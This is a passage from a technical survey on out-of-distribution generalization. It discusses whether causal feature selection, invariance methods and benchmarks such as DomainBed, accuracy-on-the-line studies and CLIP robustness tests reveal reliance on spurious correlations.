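Anyone who sorts hundreds of features by hand will make mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether a single mistake could change the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, and separately added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. For these checks and the other supplementary tests, they trained about 468,000 more models. Some subsets clearly beat the full set only in the ASSISTments task, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly and the environments are schools.

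All of the better subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so the one feature whose removal helped was causal. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools, so a model may have seen too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are, even if their difficulty is the same everywhere. Toyota and Fukumizu's proof that IRM is optimal does not apply to this situation, because it requires the training environments to cover all values of the invariant features.

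The 500 random feature subsets would probably miss a rare stable set, because the income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models, using Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changed. In the income task, the relations for place of birth and race changed more than most, though both features were in the causal set. The same was true of age and of difficulties with vision and thinking in a task about public health insurance. The relations for many non-causal features changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or there are unobserved confounders. They also conclude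 that models with all features did better because they could use the stable non-causal ones.

Their measurements do not show that the labels are wrong, because a single cause can be unstable even if the full set of causes is stable. For example, if income depends on birthplace and education, and these are more strongly correlated in one region than in another, birthplace alone will predict income differently in the two regions, even if the labels are correct and there are no hidden variables.

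Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. But a user without labels from the test environment cannot check stability there, and half of the tasks had too few training environments to check it across those. If stability matters and causality does not, the proper test would be to select features that are stable across the training environments and compare them with the full set. Invariant causal prediction is one attempt to select such features, and it usually found no stable set.

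Their simulation, in which the causal feature alone did better after a reversal, used the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 at test. If this equation describes how y comes about, the label "non-causal" is wrong: r is a cause of y, and reversing s changes the mechanism that the causal argument assumes is fixed. The experiment would then compare a model that knows one cause with a model that knows all of them, after the effects of the others have reversed.

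The experiment illustrates the causal argument correctly under another reading, in which r is non-causal. Suppose a hidden variable H causes y, and r consists of indicators of H that point one way in training and the opposite way at test. The true mechanism is then y = a·x + H + noise, which never changes. Predicting H from r gives the same equation as before, with the same reversal of s. The data are the same under both readings, so the simulation cannot show which is right. It also cannot show that real non-causal features reverse, and Machlanski and colleagues themselves report that these features barely changed in the datasets of Nastl and Hardt.

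### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of models with all features to hidden confounding shift. In their account, an unobserved variable U influences both the features X and the label Y. If the distribution of U changes between environments, the frequencies of inputs and labels and the relation between them can all change. The distribution of X and Y given U stays the same, but a model without access to U cannot use this invariance directly.

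The equations in their synthetic data are

X = 0.3U + noise, Y = X − 2U + noise.

U averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Suppose that U and both noise terms have a variance of 1 within each environment. The best slope for predicting Y from X is then 0.45 within each environment. But the average of X is 1.2 higher in the second environment than in the first, and the average of Y is 6.8 lower, so the best slope for the pooled data is −1.07. This reversal is the Simpson's paradox described earlier. In a test environment where U averages 4, Y averages −6.8, but the pooled regression predicts about −1.3 for an example with an average X.

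Giving the model summary statistics of X for each environment helps, because the average of X indicates the average of U. A regression with this extra input recovers the slope of 0.45 and predicts −6.8 in that test environment. This method needs a batch of unlabelled examples from the new environment, and it extrapolates correctly here because all the relations are linear.

The other remedy is to add proxies, features that depend on U but neither cause Y nor result from it. Each proxy is a noisy measurement of U, so a model with enough of them can estimate U for each example, and its slope for X approaches the true effect of 1. The error fell when Reddy and colleagues increased the number of proxies from 0 to 20, and also when they used a single proxy and reduced its noise.

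The missing age variable in the diabetes task may be a real case of this kind. Older people are more likely to have diabetes, high blood pressure or a past stroke, so the last two carry information about age, whatever their causal relation to diabetes. Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern when they removed non-causal features one at a time. OOD accuracy fell significantly without the survey year or marital status (for income), the state (for hypertension) or the hospital (for sepsis). None of these is an obvious direct cause, but each could carry information about local conditions or the kinds of people in the data.

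Reddy and colleagues generalise the argument using mutual information. Let φ be the features that a model computes from X, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. The information that φ contains about the label can be written in two ways:

I(φ; Y) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ),

I(φ; Y) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y).

Averaging the two, and subtracting the information that the final prediction fails to use, gives their decomposition of predictive information:

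I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term measures how well the features predict the label within an environment. The terms in brackets measure the shifts between environments in the labels, in the relation between features and labels, in the features, and in the features for a given label. According to the formula, lowering I(φ; E) can also lower the predictive information, which is a drawback of methods that remove all information about the environment from the features.

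They then claim that the bracketed terms are zero under hidden confounding if the features are all causes of the label or all effects of it. This leaves the information within environments minus the unused information, so a model should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

This result seems too strong. Suppose two equally common environments are so different that either X or Y alone reveals which one an example came from. With φ = X, I(Y; E) and I(φ; E) are both 1 bit, while I(Y; E | φ) and I(φ; E | Y) are both 0, so the bracketed terms add one bit. The synthetic example above meets the conditions of the claim and approaches this case as the two averages of U move apart. The paper's practical advice does not depend on the claim, because the example supports it directly.

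It is less clear that hidden confounding explains the results on real data. Reddy and colleagues found all the kinds of shift they measured in the eight datasets, but several unrelated changes could produce the same pattern. Some of their estimates are also impossibly large. For seven datasets, they estimate that the relation between features and label changes by about 2 bits, but a two-valued label can contain at most 1 bit. They also used the language model GPT-4o to generate possible hidden confounders. The candidates were plausible and included state policies that affect both household income and the use of food stamps, but nobody has measured them and shown that including them removes the advantage of the non-causal features.

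Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues concluded in *When Shifts Happen* (ICLR 2026) that non-causal features help a model approximate invariance. If they are right, the first position in this debate should be corrected rather than rejected. When some causes are hidden, a set of features that includes good proxies for them can have a more stable relation to the label than the observed causes alone.

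### The feature-selection rule and the minimax theorem

Nastl and Hardt's results refute the rule that restricting a model to features experts believe to be causes improves OOD accuracy on tabular data like theirs. As Nastl and Hardt say, the results do not refute the theorem that the full set of causes is minimax optimal. The theorem assumes that all the causes are available to the model, but the diabetes task lacks age. Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

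The theorem also concerns the worst case over unlimited shifts, while each task tests models on a few real groups of people. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the causal features performed better only when the shift was large and affected the anti-causal features alone.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why using all features works. If environments differ only in how common each kind of example is, the best classifier for one is also the best for the others, provided that the frequencies depend only on the features or that the features fully determine the label. This can fail if the frequency of the label changes independently, as in the pneumonia epidemic.

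In their view, "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques", who would need to show them working on real data. They mention some candidates, such as predicting which pneumonia patients are safe to treat at home. In hospital records, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could predict that they are safe to treat at home. But asthma is itself a plausible cause of death from pneumonia, so removing non-causal features would not solve this problem, and a model would have to account for the treatment.

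A hospital database whose recording system changed in 2008 may also provide evidence for causal modelling. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate after the change, while models that used measurements grouped into clinical concepts remained surprisingly accurate. This supports causal modelling only if those concepts reflect causal relationships, which is uncertain. Nastl and Hardt also point to promising results on two image datasets, Terra Incognita and a version of PACS with added spurious correlations.

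The later intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues partly meets the challenge, since anchor regression improved OOD performance on real hospital data. But anchor regression can keep every feature, including non-causal ones, and reduces reliance on those whose shifts would cause large errors. Its success therefore supports modelling how environments differ rather than discarding all non-causal features.

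## Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

On Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models trained on all the features beat models trained on only the causal ones, and no algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM's average by more than a point. These results may mean that spurious features are mostly harmless, or that the spurious correlations in these datasets barely change between training and test. If the correlations barely change, the results have little bearing on the argument for invariance.

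### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence for the first reading comes from plotting many models at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks, and compared each model's ID accuracy with its OOD accuracy. On most datasets the points lay close to a line of the form

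Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, models with ID accuracies of 84% and 97.7% have OOD accuracies of about 69% and 93%. OOD accuracy can be far below ID accuracy on the line, but whatever raises ID accuracy also raises OOD accuracy.

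In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
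| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or removing some of its training data moved it along the line but not off it.

If models often gained ID accuracy from correlations that break out of distribution, the models with the highest ID accuracy should have some of the lowest OOD accuracies. Many researchers therefore took the upward line as evidence that such correlations are rare. Miller and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether raising ID accuracy is the best way to raise OOD accuracy, and they reported exceptions. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not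 remove the scatter.

### Inverse correlations

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, re-examined Camelyon17 with a different choice of models. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and refitted the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes over the training data. In nearly all the networks, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They then refitted the layers with a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalises them for responding to the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies, and their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

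This pattern is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes over the data, the points formed a vertical line with no visible trade-off. A large study by Wenzel and others had reported the same vertical line and found no inverse correlations. According to Teney and colleagues, such studies vary the architecture, but different architectures often end up with similar biases.

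They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. On such data, someone who picks the model with the best ID accuracy will discard the models that do best OOD.

An inverse correlation does not prove that spurious features caused it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with nuisance features (those irrelevant to the label) can be enough to produce one.

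### When reliance on a spurious feature lowers the score

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line is a product of the test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. As in their earlier workshop paper, the non-causal correlations must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise. They call a benchmark misspecified if it contains no such shift, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

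The cow example shows why. Suppose each model follows the background in a share q of the pictures and the shape in the rest. The background is right 85% of the time in training and a share b of the time at test, while the shape is right 75% of the time in both. Then

ID accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10q,

OOD accuracy = 0.75 + (b − 0.75)q.

Models that use the background more have higher ID accuracy. Their OOD accuracy is also higher if b is above 0.75, and lower if b is below it. At b = 0.80 the correlation has weakened, but the points still slope upwards because the background is still the better predictor. On the beach, where b = 0.20, they slope steeply downwards.

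Inferring from an upward line that a test set is harmless is less secure, because the line is informative only if the models vary in how much they rely on the spurious feature, and not just in general skill. Suppose every model follows the background in 30% of the pictures, but some recognise shapes much better than others. Each model's accuracy on the beach is then 19.5 percentage points below its ID accuracy, so the models lie on a perfect upward line. Yet a model that recognises 75% of the shapes gets only 58.5% of the beach pictures right, and would get 75% if it ignored the background. Teney and colleagues' result on Camelyon17 suggests that this problem arises in practice.

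Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading OOD datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. A later study by Salaudeen and colleagues, which used up to 4,200 models for each standard test set, reports correlations of 0.89 for one of the camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita, 0.86 for chest X-rays from a new hospital system and 0.81 for the sketches in PACS. By the proposed standard, none of these tests is suitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. Camelyon17 comes closer to meeting the standard because Miller and colleagues found scatter in its results, but the later study reports a positive correlation there too, using its own 944 models. ColoredMNIST meets the standard by design when the test environment reverses the colours.

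Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend finding better datasets by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that are likely to disrupt correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case in which a correlation can fail. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so patients who still need a diagnosis don't have one. If the test images come from hospitals that also X-ray patients after treatment, the model can score well and still miss the undiagnosed patients, for whom it would be most useful.

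### Searching for the examples where better models do worse

A test set can also contain harmful shifts that the average hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracies.
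2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every OOD example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

The correlation is computed across models after the probit transformation. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The weights tend towards 0 or 1, so the result is close to an ordinary subset. The table gives the largest subsets in which the correlation was below −0.3.

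| Test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

With so many examples to choose from, a search might find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the final correlation on models not used in the search. When those models also came from different architecture families, the correlation changed in strength but the conclusions held. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so the search did not simply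 pick out hard examples. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, gave similar results. Separate searches for different subset sizes chose many of the same examples.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out causes other than spurious correlations. If a photograph of a coyote is labelled "bobcat", a good model will predict "coyote" and be marked wrong, while a poor model may guess "bobcat" and be marked right. Mislabelled examples could therefore produce an inverse correlation in any group of models. The check on the most misclassified examples does not exclude this, because when almost every model fails, accuracy varies too little to show much of a trend in either direction. Running the same search on held-out ID data would help. If it found subsets of similar size there, a shift between environments could not be the cause.

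The contents of the subsets are only partly known. In Terra Incognita, some of the excluded pictures showed centred bobcats in daylight, while the selected ones included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. For the X-rays, medical records allowed a closer comparison. The share of images labelled "no finding" was almost the same in the subset as in the full set (39% and 38%), so a change in label frequency does not explain the result. A category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining around the lungs) was more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%. The proportions by sex and race and the frequency of medical devices also differed significantly. For the photograph datasets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what set the subsets apart, but the answers, such as "extreme weather conditions", were not reliable.

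A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the harm. The correlation was 0.86 over the full X-ray set but −0.60 in the largest subset. Suppose that a model with 10 points more ID accuracy is 1 point worse on three quarters of the test images and 20 points better on the rest. A hospital would probably still choose that model, because it is about 4 points better overall. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The models could rank this way whether the differences between them were small or large.

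In the preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy on the line as "often" an artefact of aggregation, while in the conference abstract they write that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. In PACS, for example, the most negative correlation the search found was close to zero once the subset had to include 60% of the sketches.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

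Some benchmarks test mainly whether a model can cope with unfamiliar inputs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate this problem from broken correlations. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and let z be the value of a feature that does not cause the label. For features with separate values, their two measures are

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values z that occur in only one environment,

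correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values z that occur in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If every test picture shows an animal on snow and no training picture does, the diversity shift in the background is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. If the test pictures come from the beach, where the backgrounds are grass and sand, both also appear in the training pictures, and only 20% of the animals stand on their usual background, the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.65.

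Nobody can list the values of z in real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an example and its label came from, and estimate the two shifts from the features it learns. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 had mostly diversity shift. ColoredMNIST, NICO (a collection of objects in different contexts) and a version of CelebA had mostly correlation shift.

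Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on the four datasets with diversity shift. Only RSC, which makes a network do without the features it relies on most, had a higher average accuracy than ERM (71.1% against 70.5%). IRM got 70.3% and the related method VREx got 70.0%. Most of the algorithms beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. IRM targets features whose relation to the label changes, and it doesn't help a model with a style of drawing it has never seen. This helps to explain IRM's poor results in DomainBed, where most of the datasets resemble the four with diversity shift.

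*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes datasets with a few strongly shifting spurious signals, such as ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, from DomainBed, whose shifts are subtler and high-dimensional. But the strength of the shift can differ between versions of the same dataset. In that paper's version of ColoredMNIST, with 2,000 training images, OOD accuracy was 90% for ERM, 91% for IRM and 93% for a model trained on grey images. In the original version, it was 17% for ERM and 67% for IRM.

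The two kinds of shift can also occur together. Terra Incognita has mostly diversity shift, yet OODSelect found an inverse correlation in a quarter of the dataset's test pictures. A low estimate of correlation shift for a whole dataset does not rule out a harmful correlation in part of it.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Methods rank differently even across benchmarks built to test spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies and found that results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues, was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++, a difference that averaging over the two benchmarks would hide.

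They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** a model trained with ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To decide which problems are similar, they measure how much the spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty:

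K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ERM model)].

The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training, which makes the spurious correlation less useful to it. A high K means the reweighted model explains the worst group much better than ERM does. Bell and colleagues raised K by strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and lowered K in Waterbirds by obscuring the backgrounds.

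Both spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
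| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, meets none of the requirements. MultiNLI meets the first two but not the third. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so spurious correlations are probably not the main reason it is difficult, which makes its disagreement with Waterbirds less surprising. *NICO++* (2023) counts it as a strength that its inputs change a lot between environments while their relation to the labels changes little. That is reasonable for a test of unfamiliar inputs, but not for a test of broken correlations.

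### The circularity objection

A defender of invariance can call a benchmark misspecified when ERM wins on it, and accept the benchmark as confirming invariance when ERM loses. If researchers sort every result this way, no result can count against the invariance view.

Some of the literature is open to this objection. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) states that "we expect ERM (naive) to perform poorly in domain generalization tasks". Bell and colleagues require ERM to fail. The most common definition of "spurious" that Bell and Wang found is a correlation that fails to generalise, which comes close to making spurious correlations harmful by definition.

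Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues can answer part of the objection, because their conditions concern the data and not ERM's score. Before training a model, anyone can see from how ColoredMNIST is built that the correlation between colour and label reverses. In hospital data, one could check whether a treatment policy or a pandemic changed a known correlation. It is reasonable to set aside a test because its correlations did not change, but not because ERM won it. However, the usual diagnostic, accuracy on the line, is calculated from the models' scores. It should be treated as a reason to examine the data, and researchers should do that before they compare ERM with its rivals.

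Invariance methods do not necessarily perform best even on benchmarks where ERM does badly. In Bell and colleagues' comparison of 22 methods, deep feature reweighting, which keeps ERM's features, did best on CelebA, and Group DRO did best on CivilComments. On MultiColorMNIST, where the spurious correlations weaken sharply, combining ordinary networks recovered much of the lost accuracy. Results on such benchmarks can therefore support or count against any of the three positions on spurious features.

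These benchmarks cannot show whether a user should give up ID accuracy for invariance. When researchers choose a test because relying on a certain feature does harm there, a model that ignores the feature has an advantage by construction. A collection of such tests can rank methods that try to ignore the feature, but it does not measure how often the harm occurs elsewhere. DomainBed has the opposite limitation, because the ties with ERM on it are informative for a user who expects new styles of image but much less so for one who expects a correlation to reverse.

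The better reply to the circularity objection is that a benchmark is valid only for a particular use. Someone classifying next year's satellite images may reasonably choose a test with accuracy on the line, because the shift between years is the one that matters. A hospital that wants to detect collapsed lungs before treatment needs test images without chest tubes. Bell and colleagues suggest measuring K on one's own data and then choosing a method that does well on the benchmark with the most similar K, though this requires labels for the suspected spurious feature.

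A reversed correlation at test time is also less of a threat when the training data already include reversals. In the ColoredMNIST experiments of *Target Conditioned Representation Independence*, adding a training environment with a milder version of the existing correlation left worst-case accuracy far below the median. Adding one with the correlation reversed brought the two much closer together.

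### How often harmful shifts occur

To choose between ERM and an invariant predictor on average accuracy, we need to estimate how often harmful shifts occur. In the cow example, the background rule is 10 points more accurate than the shape rule where the correlation is as strong as in training, and 55 points less accurate on the beach. If every new environment is one of these two types, the shape rule is more accurate on average when more than about 15% of them resemble the beach. With real data, we usually know neither the size of these differences nor how often harmful shifts occur. A correlation can also weaken considerably before relying on it does harm, as in the regression example.

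None of the studies above provides that frequency. Miller and colleagues chose datasets that were available, many of them re-creations of an existing test set, where one would expect correlations to survive. Teney and colleagues looked for inverse correlations and found them in most of the datasets they tried, but these were a few datasets already popular in OOD research. The audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues shows that most leading benchmarks lack a strong harmful shift on average, or at least that the usual collections of models do not reveal one. Such shifts may still be common in deployment, because the benchmarks' creators did not sample them from the places where models are used.

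OOD scores may also be a poor guide to how models perform after deployment. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared OOD results for question-answering models with previously documented failures of such models, and challenged the assumption that OOD tests capture those failures.

For some users, the frequency of harmful environments is the wrong thing to measure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues object to the view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate, using the example of gender and occupation. Because the two are correlated almost everywhere, a model that infers one from the other can do well on average in every new environment. It will still be wrong more often about people who do not fit the pattern, and every environment includes such people, even the one the model was trained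 on. Average OOD accuracy would not reveal this however many environments were tested, but worst-group accuracy would if someone had recorded the groups.

To estimate how often whole environments are harmful, researchers would need to follow deployed models and record every new site or period, including those where nothing went wrong. They would also need to choose the environments before looking at the models' accuracy, or the sample would favour dramatic failures or convenient datasets.

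## Tests in large pretrained models

Whether a test environment is new to a model depends on the model's training data. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, including sketches, paintings and animals in unusual places, so a test set that is out of distribution for an ImageNet network may not be for CLIP. CLIP may do well on such a test because broad pretraining supplied many useful features, or because the training data included pictures much like those in the test. To find out, researchers have removed such pictures from the training data and retrained CLIP.

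### Removing familiar pictures

The first of these experiments removed only close matches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) studied LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch test pictures, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on duplicated sketches but 35% on those without a close match.

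For each test sketch, researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training pictures. Training CLIP without them reduced its accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, while ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would get about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

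The deletion left many other sketches in the training data. Deleting pictures similar to a test sketch of a dog, for example, would remove other sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that renditions (sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures) still made up at least 6.4% of a dataset pruned in this way. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used the classifiers to assemble new training sets. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million pictures each. The test sets exclude pictures of the wrong kind.

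| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP classified less than half as many renditions correctly when it was trained without them. The ratio between the first two models' accuracies on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so collecting more photographs does not seem to close the gap. The classifier that selected the photographs had a precision of 98%, so about a million of the 57 million pictures may not have been photographs, and the 17.8% figure may be slightly too high.

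Photographs did help a little with renditions, as models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that training on a wider range of styles also improves accuracy on an unseen test style, though not to the level of a model trained on that style. Models that had seen some classes in the test style were often slightly worse on the remaining classes than models that had never seen the style.

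These results change how we should read the WiSE-FT experiments, which averaged the weights of zero-shot CLIP and a fine-tuned version. If OpenAI's training data resembled LAION, the gains on paintings and sketches came partly from restoring what CLIP had learned from other paintings and sketches. This does not explain the gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, because CLIP trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness on tests like these as CLIP trained on all of LAION.

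Sketches mainly test unfamiliar inputs, so the experiments also leave open whether CLIP relies on correlations that break.

### What fine-tuning adds

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how much of a fine-tuned model's accuracy comes from pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, they used CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into vectors, to measure the cosine similarity between each DomainBed test picture and a caption containing its correct label. This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the picture's similarity to its closest match in LAION did.

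They then used the score to divide the test pictures. They discarded those below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often had the label written in the picture. They split the rest at 0.21 into poorly and well aligned pictures. The table gives average accuracies over five datasets.

| Method | Well-aligned pictures | Poorly aligned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% |
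| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL (similar features in all environments) | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MPA (weight averaging during training) | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO (keeps features close to CLIP's) with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood (keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse on the well-aligned images, and the most successful methods limited how much training changed the model. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on pretrained features rather than learning new ones that generalise.

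Some of the drop on poorly aligned pictures is unrelated to pretraining. Their labelled objects tend to be small, and even the model trained on the test environment loses 15 points on them. A fairer measure is the gap between a method and that model, which for the best method is 6 points on well-aligned pictures and 19 on poorly aligned ones. The division is also somewhat circular, because CLIP probably already classifies a picture correctly if the picture's vector is close to its label's.

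Weight averaging beat ERM by 9 points on the well-aligned pictures and 6 on the others, which gives it some support. The comparison does not show whether the reason was more diverse features, less random variation or flatter minima. CORAL did slightly worse than ERM on both groups, but it does not target the relation between features and label, so this is weak evidence against IRM. Terra Incognita remained the hardest dataset. On its poorly aligned pictures, the best method got 24.9% and the model trained on the test environment got 83.2%. A network of this size can therefore learn to classify most of these pictures, but none did so when trained only on the other camera locations.

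### CLIP and misleading backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs for testing models when the usual link between animal and background is broken. Its common group shows each animal against a frequent background, and its counter group shows the animal against a plausible but unusual one. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, gives the example of polar bears on grass.

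CLIP models of different designs, trained on different data, were notably less accurate on the counter group, though larger models and better training data reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the same backgrounds had little influence on ImageNet models. They also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective cannot provide extra robustness, which fits the evidence that its training images matter more.

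The comparison with ImageNet models is less informative than it looks. The dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, argues that earlier robustness tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models and so may have favoured CLIP. CounterAnimal may have the opposite bias because, according to Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) in *Concept Regions Matter*, its two groups were divided by CLIP's own accuracy. If backgrounds are chosen because CLIP does badly on them, another kind of model will usually do less badly.

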